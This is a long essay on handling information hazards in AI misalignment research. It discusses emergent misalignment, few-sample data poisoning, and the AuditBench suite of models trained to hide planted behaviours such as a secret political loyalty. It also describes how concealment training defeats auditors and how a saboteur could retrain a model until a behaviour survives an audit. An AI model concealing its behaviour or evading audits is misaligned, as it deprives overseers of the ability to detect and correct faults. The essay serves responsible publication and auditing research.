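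Follow-up papers that explain emergent misalignment, or show that a few hundred good examples can suppress it, draw attention to a remedy along with the problem. Papers that compare datasets by the damage they do are closer to a list of the best options for a saboteur. Domingues and colleagues' comparison of thirteen datasets and Ye and colleagues' scores for thousands are both of this second kind, whatever their purpose. A newspaper article about a chatbot that praises Hitler is much more vivid than either but much less useful to a saboteur.

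### Restraint without secrecy

The usual way to handle an attention hazard is to limit publicity, emphasise defences and avoid ranking the worst options. Much of the reasoning comes from biosecurity. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public row over whether a result should have been published reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear most, and rewards researchers who want notoriety. They recommend disclosing hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They add that a few sophisticated adversaries will probably find an easy idea on their own, but publicising it can be risky when adversaries are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have thought of it. This second group could poison public web data, since anyone can put up a web page.

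A rule against rankings is hard to follow in machine learning, where researchers usually show that a result is real by publishing scores that compare methods. A team can sometimes rank the defences instead, by reporting how well each detection method does across a whole collection of attacks, and share the scores for individual attacks only with people building detectors.

Restraint in publicity is easier, but the poisoning study shows that it tends to fail in titles. Souly and colleagues wrote of a "near-constant" number of documents, and Anthropic's post warned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But Anthropic titled the post *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, although the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The later coverage shows that headlines spread more widely than caveats. A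 title that gave the range of model sizes tested would have alerted developers just as well and made the attack sound less certain to succeed.

None of this means keeping the information secret, which can draw more attention than publishing it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and explore it harder. Georgy Flyorov made this inference when papers on fission disappeared from Western journals. In the model, visible concealment raises q.

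The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph because she was worried about her privacy and safety. Jansen and Martin (2015) point out in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that few people would have known about the picture if she had not tried to have it removed. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three causes: censorship is interesting in itself, it suggests that the hidden information is worth having, and it offends people enough to make them resist. All three depend on somebody noticing the censorship. The famous examples are therefore a biased sample, because hardly anyone hears about suppression that works.

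Whether holding back information draws attention to it depends mostly on timing. Nobody notices a press release that a laboratory decided not to write, or a table left out of the first draft. But if the laboratory asks a journalist to take down a story, or deletes a table after readers have seen it, it shows everyone watching which part it considers dangerous.

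## Code and training pipelines as template hazards

A worked example shows someone how to carry out a known way of doing harm, whereas publicity can make them more likely to choose it without showing them how. Bostrom covers such examples under template hazard, a risk that arises because "the presentation of a template enables distinctive modes of information transfer". He never defines a template or explains what is distinctive about the transfer, so his examples are more helpful than this description.

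### A process to copy and a character to absorb

In some of Bostrom's examples, a firm's processes or organisational structure may give it an advantage, and a competitor may copy them. He calls such information implicit, presumably because it can spread without being written down. A competitor can learn it by watching how the firm makes and markets its products, taking those products apart or hiring its staff.

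His other example is a bad role model, who can do harm because people form their personalities partly by emulating others, often without intending to or noticing. He thinks this happens through "a kind of social osmosis", which affects even people who know that the role model is bad and would rather not be influenced. Someone who hopes to write well, for instance, might avoid reading too much trash.

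Deliberately copying a process carries different risks from unintentionally absorbing a character. A competitor who copies a process wants the result and chooses which parts to take, while someone who reads trashy writing picks up bad habits without wanting to. Assessing a process therefore requires asking who can now do something they couldn't do before, whereas for a character the relevant questions are who will be exposed to it and how far its influence will spread.

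Bostrom cites the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for the business examples, and later research in their tradition uses the word "template" more precisely. D'Adderio (2014), in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, uses it for a working example or superior routine, such as one that a fast-food chain reproduces at each new branch. Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, contrast templates with principles, which a firm can follow without consulting a working example. In Bostrom's scheme, a principle would be an idea, and the hazard of a template is whatever the working example adds to that idea.

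### Whether a repository is data or a template

At first, a code repository seems closer to a data hazard than a template hazard, because Bostrom's templates are implicit. Code is fully explicit, and anyone with the right hardware can run it unchanged.

Many people who download research code want to make something slightly different from the original. They change the model, the subject matter or the scoring, and rely on the repository to show which steps the work needs, in what order, and how to tell whether it succeeded. A competitor learns much the same things from a rival's factory. The firms in Bostrom's example never wrote their processes down, but that difference seems incidental, since a written process is easier to copy.

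D'Adderio describes a conflict between copying and adapting that researchers call the replication dilemma. A firm that copies a process exactly can trace faults by comparing the copy with the original. Adapting the process to a new site makes that comparison less useful, but refusing to adapt it means giving up improvements. In a three-year study of how an electronics company transferred the production of a computer server, D'Adderio found that staff pursued both aims at once, using some practices to keep the copy faithful to the original and others to improve on it. Programmers do something similar when they run a repository unchanged to see that it works and then start editing it. They use the unchanged code as data and the edited code as a template, so how to classify a file depends on which of these uses could do harm.

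Configuration files record the settings of a training run and are mostly data. The values suit a particular model and dataset, so someone with a different model may have to find new ones. The files are weak data hazards when a trial run costs a few dollars, and stronger ones when each attempt takes days on many processors. A configuration file that lists the stages of a long pipeline in order is closer to a short template.

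Scripts that generate training data are templates. If somebody changes a few words in a script that asks a language model for bad medical advice, it will produce bad legal advice instead. In their replies to referees, published in the peer review file for the *Nature* paper *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues point out that every dataset then known to cause broad misalignment, apart from the "evil numbers", paired innocent requests with harmful answers, whether the subject was medicine, law, security or sport. The teams behind these datasets may never have used one another's scripts. The pattern can be described in one sentence, so a simple script adds little to the hazard of the finding. A script that also tests its output and searches for better examples would add more, because its steps take longer to work out.

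Other teams have also used evaluation code as a template. When a referee objected that the paper's test set was small, Betley and colleagues replied that later teams had kept using the paper's questions, which they took as a sign that the field had accepted the questions. Wang and colleagues had also adapted the scoring, with a stricter rubric. Such copying is mostly good for science because it makes results comparable. A wrongdoer could use the tests to check whether a model had become misaligned, but someone with a particular harm in mind would test for that harm instead.

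The more likely harm is that other researchers adopt a weak test. The paper's eight main questions drew misaligned answers much more often than the questions fixed in advance, so a team that copies only the eight may overstate how often its own model misbehaves. This is the "bad role model" form of template hazard, since researchers can copy the paper's methods along with its code.

### What the referees asked about

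One referee noted that the repository contained the datasets and clear instructions for repeating every experiment, and called it a "valuable resource for the community". In the second round of review, the same referee added that the code ran. Another referee found the code well structured and well documented but had not tried to run it.

A referee also said that the paper should test defences against the vulnerability it introduced, or explain why none were possible. Betley and colleagues replied that the subject was too large for the paper and summarised other teams' work instead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, bad medical advice caused misalignment only when it made up at least 25% of the training data, a lower threshold than the one for insecure code, so diluting bad examples with good ones can help. Betley and colleagues argued that developers can't take such measures until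 they know about the effect, and that the paper's main contribution was to tell them. The referee repeated the complaint in the second round, and the team again said that new experiments on defences were outside the paper's scope.

The replies do discuss misuse. The same referee doubted that anyone would train a model on such data in practice. Betley and colleagues answered with a list of realistic threats, including deliberate data poisoning and malicious fine-tuning by customers, and mentioned that OpenAI's automatic checks had not flagged their datasets as malicious. In the second round, they explained at length how misuse differs from misalignment.

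All of this was meant to show that the finding was new and important. Neither the referees nor the authors asked whether the repository would make an attack easier. The replies link to complete datasets so that the referees can inspect them. The referees' reports have a heading for remarks on code availability but none for the risks of releasing it.

Asking this question would probably have changed little for this paper, because a broadly misaligned model is of little use to a wrongdoer. The question matters more when a pipeline produces something a wrongdoer might want.

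### A simpler route to a hidden objective

The December 2025 replication of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective used a pipeline of this kind. Anthropic had trained its model in three stages. Sheshadri and colleagues kept the order of the stages but replaced the middle one, which had included reinforcement learning, with a simpler technique. Reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure that public software supports poorly.

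The simplification makes the template more hazardous because more people can repeat the process with another objective. A large laboratory could already have worked from Anthropic's account, but any small group that can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model could use the new version. Someone who looked only for data hazards would miss this change, because the released weights and training data would be exactly as dangerous if a harder technique had produced them.

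The group also reported that a still simpler substitute failed. It taught the model to exploit the flaws it had practised on, but the skill carried over poorly to other flaws. An imitator who reads this can avoid trying the same substitute.

Withholding the files would have left much of this hazard in place. Baden-Fuller and Winter studied two organisations and found that copying from principles can sometimes be as fast and cheap as copying from a template, with results of similar quality. "A simpler technique works in the middle stage" is a principle, and a well-prepared reader who knew which technique was meant could act on it without any files. The UK AI Security Institute got inconsistent results when it rebuilt Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, which suggests that this doesn't always work well, though the missing details may not be the cause.

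The replica was better than the original at hiding its objective from two styles of questioning, which exposed the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts and almost never exposed the replica. It was also much less likely to exploit scoring flaws it had only just read about. Sheshadri and colleagues had changed both the base model and the middle stage, so they couldn't tell which change caused these differences. D'Adderio's dilemma also applies to wrongdoers, who would find an altered pipeline harder to repair when it went wrong.

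This model is not much of a threat. Most of the flaws it exploits are silly, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that end by recommending a film, though one discourages it from telling sick people to see a doctor. An imitator would be more interested in the steps that give a model an aim and teach it to deny having it, since the same steps could be used with a worse aim. The announcement explains why the model is useful to auditors but doesn't discuss this possibility. The simplification helps university groups that want to build practice models for auditors, like those in AuditBench, just as much, and these groups probably far outnumber the people who want a secretly disloyal model.

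### Learning a character from example conversations

The idea of a bad role model fits a model in training better than a person reading code. When a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice, that assistant is the role model, and the model in training can pick up much more than the advice. A *Nature* referee suggested that training seems to infer the motives that would have led to an answer and to strengthen them. People under a bad influence also tend to copy more than the specific acts they saw.

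The models' internal activity gives this some support. Betley and colleagues told the referees about the five patterns of activity that Wang and colleagues had found most effective for increasing or reducing misalignment. The strongest was the "toxic persona", three involved sarcasm or satire, and the fifth involved descriptions of what not to do. Together they resemble a character, a mocking adviser who gives the opposite of sensible advice.

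Another referee thought the talk of personas went too far, because only a minority of answers were misaligned and the tests had used a high "temperature", which makes a model's word choice more random. Betley and colleagues then tested GPT-4o at lower temperatures, and the misalignment persisted without a clear pattern. They offered an intuition, which they admitted was not rigorous, that a request activates several personas at once and chance decides which one answers. This would make the model less consistent than a person with a corrupted character usually is.

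The analogy with human role models also fails because Bostrom's osmosis needs only exposure, while the insecure-code examples had this effect only when a model was trained on them, not when researchers put them in its prompt. A published transcript therefore does not corrupt a model until a developer trains on it, either deliberately or through careless scraping.

Human imitation also depends on who the example is. Reports of a suicide have the most influence when the person was a celebrity or resembled the reader, according to *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's guidance for journalists. Fine-tuning adjusts a model towards whatever answers the developer has put in the assistant's place, whether or not the model admires or identifies with anyone. In subliminal learning, those answers can be strings of numbers that show no personality.

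The examples may activate a character rather than supply one, since Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model already contained a toxic persona from pre-training. This would be closer to what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description triggers psychological processes that dry prose would not. Bostrom was writing about human readers, but the label fits well with the finding that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the users in the examples had asked for it.

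So a model need not be shielded from all bad behaviour. Bostrom himself warns that too much fear of bad influences is stultifying, and says that people can become wiser by knowing something about the dark side.

### How journalists handle imitation

The usual ways to limit imitation are to omit details of the method and to change how the story is told. Guidance on reporting suicide is the best-developed example. It addresses the Werther effect, which takes its name from Goethe's 1774 novel and the suicides that followed it. Bostrom uses the effect to illustrate the harm that role models can do.

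*Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which suicides rose by 13% after extensive media coverage, and suicides by a particular method rose by 30% when the coverage had reported that method. *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content* specifies that the 13% figure applies to the one or two months after news of a celebrity's suicide.

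WHO advises journalists not to describe the method or name the place of a suicide, and to be especially careful when the method is unusual, because coverage can spread a new one quickly. If a story does mention the method, it should do so once, in general terms, in the middle. Reports should not romanticise the death or reduce it to a single cause, and they should say where readers can find help. WHO also wants more stories about people who came through a crisis, because these seem to reduce suicidal thoughts slightly among vulnerable readers. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide.

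This guidance has changed what newspapers print. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third. It is much less certain that suicides fell. Only three studies measured them, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall, with a range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. All the studies compared periods before and after the guidelines, so something else may have caused the changes.

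### What machine learning can borrow

Newspapers can omit the method because readers can understand that someone has died without knowing how. In machine learning, the method is a large part of the finding, and other researchers can't check a result without it. WHO's extra caution about unusual methods is a more useful model here. Leaving out an ordinary fine-tuning script protects nothing, since public libraries contain equivalents. There is a stronger case for leaving out a step that nobody else has published, particularly if it helps a fault go undetected during inspection. Sheshadri and colleagues printed the instructions they had used to generate examples of concealment. Auditors could have practised on the finished model without those instructions, but researchers who wanted to build a different test model would have had less to work from.

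One way to change the framing can be to release a defence along with the fault. WHO's stories of recovery give readers something better to imitate, and a repository can do the same by including working code that detects or repairs the misalignment it produces. This is more useful than a paragraph about mitigation because people adapt code that already runs. The referee who wanted defences was asking for roughly this, which seems reasonable when a paper's code makes a fault much easier to reproduce. It will sometimes be too much work for one team, and a known fault with no repair may still be worth publishing.

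A team can also reframe its text in case models later train on it. The insecure-code comparison suggests that a transcript does less damage if the user in it has asked for a demonstration of bad behaviour. The request has to be part of the conversation, because a scraper may drop a warning printed at the top of the page. This could work for transcripts that only illustrate a result, but not for a dataset meant to misalign a model, because the request would defeat the dataset's purpose. The comparison also involved only fine-tuning, so it is only tentative evidence that the reframing might help in pre-training.

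Scotti Requena and colleagues think suicide-reporting guidelines work better when journalists help write and introduce them. The largest fall in suicides was in Austria, and it was clearest in regions where the people who wrote the guidelines had worked closely with the media. AI researchers would probably also take more notice of rules they had helped write. Journals could add a question about imitation next to the one on code availability, but they would often ask it too late. By the time Betley and colleagues answered *Nature*'s second round of reviews, their preprint had been public for more than seven months and other papers had cited it 72 times.

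## Releases that fall under several categories at once

A large release can contain several kinds of hazard, and a recipient may be able to use one part to rebuild another. For example, AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, includes 56 misaligned models, their training data, the pipeline that generated the data, an automated investigator that questions the models, and a framework for scoring the investigator's guesses.

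### What the release was for and what it found

Auditors had only a handful of models to test their tools on, so AuditBench introduced a larger and more varied set with 14 behaviours. Flattery appears in almost every conversation, but other behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some of the models give researchers from Anthropic only praise and everyone else ordinary feedback. All the models play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company.

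The team taught each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. Some of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides its faults. The team therefore trained them to conceal it, using two methods. The 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two concealment methods give 56 models. In the announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger concealment training reduced confessions from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on conversations.

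The investigator, itself a language model, questioned each model and then named up to ten behaviours it suspected. Averaged over the tools it could use, its success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the easiest of the four training combinations. It was 22.2% on the hardest combination, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped less, and they tended to lower the investigator's success rate slightly on models with the stronger concealment training.

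The team does not discuss misuse in the paper, its appendices or the announcement. It comes closest in its instructions to the helper models that wrote test prompts, where it says the planted behaviour "isn't harmful/toxic". That line was meant to explain the exercise to the helpers, not to assess the release, and it is too favourable a description of a model with a secret political loyalty.

### A category for each component

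The weights are data hazards, although recipients can use them without building anything. The training data are data hazards too, because what a model learns depends on their exact contents.

The invented documents could also contaminate training data. The team generated 40,000 for each behaviour, 560,000 in all, and a developer's scraper could pick up any that are online in readable form. But the documents describe the faults of PRISM-4, a fictional assistant, and the team found that they produced the behaviour in a model told to act as PRISM-4. A future model that absorbed them by accident might only learn about the faults of an assistant that doesn't exist. The team didn't test this for pre-training, but using a fictional name looks like an easy precaution.

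The generation pipeline is a template. It turns a short description of a behaviour into training data, so anyone who changes the description gets data for a different behaviour. Much of the template is in the paper as well as in the code, because the paper's appendix includes the pipeline's prompts.

The investigator and the scoring framework are also templates, but people who copy them mostly learn how to look for hidden behaviour. A saboteur could use the investigator to check whether a planted behaviour would survive an audit, and retrain the model until it did. But auditors can also use the investigator, and they can improve it.

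The finding that a model can learn to hide a fault is only a minor idea hazard, since Anthropic had already published an example in its auditing game. The comparison of the four training combinations is more of an attention hazard, because it shows which one auditors find hardest. The comparison would be difficult to leave out, because an auditor who tested a tool only on the easiest models would be far too confident in it.

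The table shows how each kind of output is usually handled. AuditBench released every kind. The rebuilding costs are rough estimates.

| Output | Category | What it takes to rebuild it | Customary handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data | The training data, a public base model and about $10 to $35 per behaviour | Open download with a warning or licence, sometimes behind a gate |
| Training data | Data, with a risk of contamination | The pipeline and roughly $100 per behaviour | Encrypted archive with canary strings, or access on approval |
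| Generation pipeline and prompts | Template | The paper's account of the method and some programming | Open release, perhaps without an unpublished step that helps a fault escape detection |
| Investigator and scoring framework | Template, mainly useful for defence | The paper's account of the method and some programming | Open release |
| Comparison of training combinations | Attention | The models, the investigator and thousands of trial runs | Publication that emphasises defences and avoids ranking the worst options |
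| Finding that models can learn concealment | Idea | Nothing, since it was already public | A decision before publication |

### What a recipient can rebuild

The components form a chain. The pipeline produces the training data, and the data and a base model produce the weights.

The last step is cheap. If each of the 6,000 conversations for a behaviour has about 1,000 tokens, the total is 6 million tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on that many tokens takes about seven processor-hours and costs about $10, on the same assumptions as for the medical dataset. Training on the 40,000 documents costs about $35 if each has 500 tokens. Concealment training adds to the cost, but probably not much. Even if these figures are several times too low, a small group could afford to rebuild any of the models.

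The team has in effect done this itself. After training the first set of models, it found that some of them continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. It traced the fault to an error in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method. It corrected the data, retrained all the affected models and repeated the experiments. Anyone with a copy of the earlier weights would still have the faulty models, but could repair them with the corrected data.

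Generating the data costs more and is harder to repeat exactly. Writing 20 million tokens of documents with a small commercial model might cost around $100. For the conversations, the team had a "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet act out each behaviour. Outsiders don't have that model and would have to use another, which might refuse to play some of the parts. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes making nearly 700 models with planted behaviours, including playing down fire risks, mostly by telling another model how to behave and training on its answers.

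Someone who has only a model's weights can recover part of what its training data were about. When the investigator had the models that favour Anthropic researchers write the user's side of a conversation, the models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Because of these links, leaving out a single item often does little to stop someone who wants a model with one of the 14 behaviours. A recipient without the weights could train the models again from the data, and one without the data would still have the finished models and could generate similar data with the pipeline.

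Unlike the weights and data, the pipeline helps someone plant a fifteenth behaviour and teach a model to hide it. Withholding it would reduce that help only if the team also cut the prompts from the appendix, and even then only modestly. The team took its document generator from earlier published work, and the paper explains the remaining steps well enough for a competent programmer to rewrite them. The prompts for concealment training are probably the part most worth withholding, since fewer people have published anything like them.

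Auditors would miss the weights most. Many could retrain one model, but few would want to retrain 56 before starting work, and those who did could no longer compare their success rates with anyone else's.

### Cheerfulness and a secret loyalty

One of the 14 behaviours is becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on, which is annoying at worst. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which could matter a great deal if a foreign ministry used the model to summarise its options.

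The model with a hidden loyalty and the excessively cheerful model are both data hazards, because the team posted the same kinds of file for each, made by the same methods from similar amounts of data. A hidden loyalty that serves a rival state is also an enemy hazard because of its effects, but excessive cheerfulness hardly fits any of Bostrom's categories for effects.

The difference in severity applies to the models and their data but not to the pipeline. Anyone who downloads the pipeline used for the cheerful model can replace the description of cheerfulness with a political loyalty. Releasing only mild behaviours would therefore limit the hazard from the weights but not from the code.

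A behaviour's name is also a poor guide to what the model does. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which have 14 billion weights. Only seven showed their intended behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. The six that failed included the models for three of the most worrying behaviours on the list: secret loyalty, planting hidden messages in training data, and writing exploitable reward functions. The flattery and self-promotion models also failed, so the failures were not limited to the more serious behaviours.

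This result doesn't apply to the larger models, which all showed their behaviours more often than the untrained model did in the AuditBench team's own tests. But it means a team that restricts files by title could restrict a model that rarely does what its title suggests.

Models with mild behaviours can also have other faults. Before the team corrected the data, one version of the cheerful model wrote the user's next message in 66.3% of its answers to a set of test prompts. After the correction, the team checked three retrained models and still found invented facts and an isolated sexual term in an unrelated answer. A team has to measure severity for each model, including the severity of behaviour it never meant to plant.

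### Two rules for a bundle

A team could restrict the whole release as tightly as its most hazardous part requires. In AuditBench that part is arguably the pipeline, because it can produce behaviours beyond those already chosen. Under this approach, if the team gave the pipeline only to vetted researchers, it would also restrict the cheerful models, the investigator and the scoring framework to them. Alternatively, it could assess each part separately, vet applicants for the pipeline and publish most of the rest openly.

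Both rules restrict the pipeline, but they lead to different decisions about the investigator, the scoring framework and the models with mild behaviours. The investigator and the scoring framework help auditors a great deal and saboteurs only a little.

The strict rule is simple and leaves no gap between the parts of a release, but it would burden auditors. Kane and colleagues wanted AuditBench models to test a method that trains a small fraction of a model's adapter on examples of a suspected behaviour and checks whether the model learns it faster than an ordinary one would. All seven models that had passed their check did. They didn't need the pipeline, but the strict rule would have made them meet whatever conditions the team set for it. *WaXup* (2026) uses all 56 of the smaller models to test another method, which trains models to report their own hidden behaviours. Under the strict rule,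 every group with a new idea would have to apply, and some would probably use a more convenient and less varied set of models instead.

With Shenoy and colleagues' method, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The group also trained two AuditBench models further, which they could not have done if they could only ask a hosted model questions. However, three of its members had also worked on AuditBench and would presumably have had the models even without an open release. The papers by Kane and colleagues and *WaXup* are better evidence of what open release adds, although Kane and colleagues think a company's fine-tuning service could be adapted to run their kind of audit without handing over the weights.

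Handling the parts of a release separately would avoid most of these problems, but it would protect nothing if done carelessly. If the team restricted the weights of the secretly loyal models but left the training conversations online, anyone who downloaded the conversations could make an equivalent model for about $10, while an honest auditor would have to apply for the original. The team would therefore have to restrict both the weights and the conversations, or neither.

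A better rule is to assess each part of a release by the worst thing a recipient could cheaply make from it. The team then treats the training data for a loyalty like the loyal model itself, and treats the pipeline according to the worst behaviour someone could plausibly ask it to produce. The investigator and the scoring framework remain open, since nobody can use them to rebuild the models or the data. This takes more work than the strict rule, because the team has to estimate what each step costs, and the estimates go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

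Even careful separation creates a problem for auditors, because the models that a team would most want to restrict are often the ones auditors most need. In its announcement, the AuditBench team says that the investigator easily finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion in ordinary conversation, but that ordinary questions often miss favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, hidden messages in training data and secret loyalty. If a team withheld the models with the last two behaviours, anyone using only the open models would have an easier test and would probably overrate their tools. Their average scores would also not be comparable with scores from the full suite.

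On balance, separate handling suits AuditBench better than the strict rule. Most auditors want the models and the investigator, so restricting the concealment prompts would hardly affect them. The case for restricting any of the weights is weaker, since a secretly loyal model that calls itself PRISM-4 is not much use to a saboteur, who could build a more suitable one. The choice would be different for, for example, a suite that taught a powerful model to sabotage safety research.

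### Splitting a release in practice

The team could easily have gated some of its releases and left the others open, because its Hugging Face account, auditing-agents, keeps its 154 models and 53 datasets in separate repositories for each behaviour and type of training. The account also separates stages of training. Judging by its name, *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* is a cheerful model from before the concealment training. A cautious team could release only models like this, but auditors would then have to practise on models that often reveal their trained behaviour.

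For a hackathon on secret loyalties, xero91 published *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, a set of ten adapters for a small Qwen model, each of which favours a particular country, company, leader or movement. The release gives the general category of each beneficiary but withholds the name, to avoid advertising which country or politician a model has learned to favour. Auditors can still test whether their tools detect that something is wrong, but they can't check whether the tools identify the right beneficiary.

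Withholding the beneficiaries' names does little to prevent misuse. The adapters favour their beneficiaries in between 50% and 100% of the tests designed to trigger this behaviour, so a user could probably work out some of the names by asking about likely candidates. The page also links to the full code for the pipeline, which someone could use to make a model loyal to a different beneficiary without knowing the missing names.

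Parts that circulate separately can also lose the explanation that came with the bundle. Featherless' *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* is a commercial host's listing for a secretly loyal PRISM-4 model, with a button to start chatting. The host describes the model as intended for general language generation and adds that its name suggests some undisclosed specialised use. This was apparently a guess, because the model card gave no details of the training. Someone who had read the AuditBench paper would know what the model was, but a customer looking for a large Llama model might not. A team that splits a bundle needs to put a warning on every model's own page, since a recipient may see only that one.

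## Whether classifying an output settles what to do with it

The table for AuditBench pairs each kind of output with a customary handling, and it would be convenient if a research team only had to find the right row. The case for working this way is a short argument:

1. Every output of misalignment research is a data, idea, attention or template hazard.
2. Each of these categories has a settled handling.
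3. That handling works for machine learning outputs.
4. Therefore, a team that has classified an output knows what to do with it.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the handling for one category never conflicts with the handling for another, and sometimes it does. Teams often gate hazardous data to protect it, but a visible gate also shows everyone which dataset the team considers dangerous, which creates an attention hazard. Neither category determines which problem is worse, so the team has to decide.

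### Hazards outside the four categories

Bostrom lists six transfer modes, and the first premise leaves out two of them, signaling and evocation. His example of a signaling hazard is a research topic that attracts crackpots. Serious academics may avoid the topic because working on it makes them look flaky. Some who do work on it unfairly lose reputation, and society loses research that the most capable people might have done.

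In misalignment research, a company that reports cheating by its own model also reveals that it looked for cheating. A competitor that never looked has nothing embarrassing to report, and customers may conclude that its models are safer. If companies respond by looking less, the publication has done harm through what it implied about the company that published it. Encrypting the dataset or cutting a step from the method would not have prevented this.

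People also learn something from a decision to withhold. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Readers of the announcement also learned that OpenAI thought its model was powerful. Any team that withholds weights as too dangerous flatters its own work, which is a reason to check its judgement.

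Evocation hazards come from the way information is presented. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to 6% of the questions fixed in advance. Readers who see one transcript of the model recommending a hitman may remember it long after they have forgotten the percentage. The vividness doesn't help a saboteur, but it may lead legislators, journalists and ordinary users to believe that such a model is hostile all the time. Printing the rate and a typical harmless answer next to the transcript would help.

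The transcript is riskier than a dry sentence about the same result because it is vivid, which is why Bostrom gives this kind of risk its own category. A defender of the four categories might call the transcript an attention hazard, but an attention hazard arises from pointing to a potent idea, and the dry sentence would do that just as well.

Enemy hazards and development hazards are effects, not transfer modes, so they don't refute the first premise, but they show that outputs with the same transfer mode may need different handling. If a team fears that a particular hostile group will use its files, it can vet applicants and turn that group away. With a development hazard, there is no such group to turn away. Suppose that ordinary software companies adopted AuditBench's concealment training as a cheap way to make their products seem better behaved. These companies would have good references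 and a plausible reason for wanting the files, so a reviewer would probably approve them.

Bostrom's discussion of military research suggests that another response to such hazards is to delay creating them. A country that is already far ahead may gain little from inventing a new generation of weapons, because its rivals will eventually copy them, leaving both sides with more destructive arsenals. Similar reasoning could apply to models trained to hide their faults. The AuditBench investigator already failed in more than three quarters of its attempts on models trained with the hardest combination of methods. Auditors therefore have little immediate need for models that hide better, and a team could reasonably put off making them until auditing tools improve.

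Adding signaling and evocation would complete the list of transfer modes, but the argument would still fail because machine learning has no settled way of handling either.

### Customs that biologists still dispute

Most conventions for handling hazardous data and ideas come from biology and security, where people still argue about them. As Lewis and colleagues describe it, US policy on dual-use biology was close to the method in the argument. It covered a project only if the work was one of seven kinds of worrying experiment and involved an organism on an official list. Lewis and colleagues accept that regulators need clear lines, but say it is easy to imagine dangerous work that the policy would not cover. In their view, no clear line separates information useful only for harm from information that is safe to share.

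People can agree on how to classify a finding and still disagree about what to do with it, as happened with the mousepox experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus had made it kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same change might help smallpox escape its vaccine. In Bostrom's terms this is an idea hazard, and everyone in the dispute could accept that label. The Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might otherwise make a similar virus by accident. Critics thought that information about making smallpox worse could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable, so nobody should have done the experiment. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone was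 not enough, which prompted work on drugs.

Researchers followed the custom of withholding hazardous data in a case involving botulinum toxin, and it seems to have backfired. Two papers in 2013 described what appeared to be a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal let the researchers publish without putting the genetic sequence in a public database. The sequence is close to Bostrom's own example of a data hazard, and withholding it was the cautious choice, but this also left few laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to find out how serious a risk is.

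A custom can, it seems, be settled even if it is sometimes wrong. Doctors disagree about hard cases and still have standard treatments. A default such as "keep hazardous data behind a gate" saves a busy team from having to think everything through, and it stops the most careless releases. But this supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's, because a team that starts from a default still has to recognise the cases in which it should do something else.

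Lewis and colleagues offer some advice for recognising them, and none of it depends on whether the information is data or an idea:

- Information is more dangerous when it adds a lot to what people could already do.
- When a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover matters most. It may be an experimental result, but it may also be a knack for carrying out some technique.
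- Information that replaces a resource the wrongdoer lacks is especially hazardous.
- The danger can change as technology gets cheaper, so researchers should consider future conditions too.
- Uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to cost more than overestimating it.

The hardest part of building a model organism that conceals its faults is probably developing and testing a way to teach concealment. A team could publish that method as a paragraph, a script or a set of examples. These formats would fall into different information hazard categories but raise the same concern.

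The advice also depends on who or what could cause the harm. Lewis and colleagues point out that a rogue state could do damage with some biological information that a terrorist couldn't use. In the H5N1 case, they count nature among the "bad actors", since keeping the mutations secret would have made it harder to watch for them in wild viruses. Ordinary commercial training has the same role in misalignment research, since it can produce a misaligned model by accident.

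### When a fix can reach the people who need it

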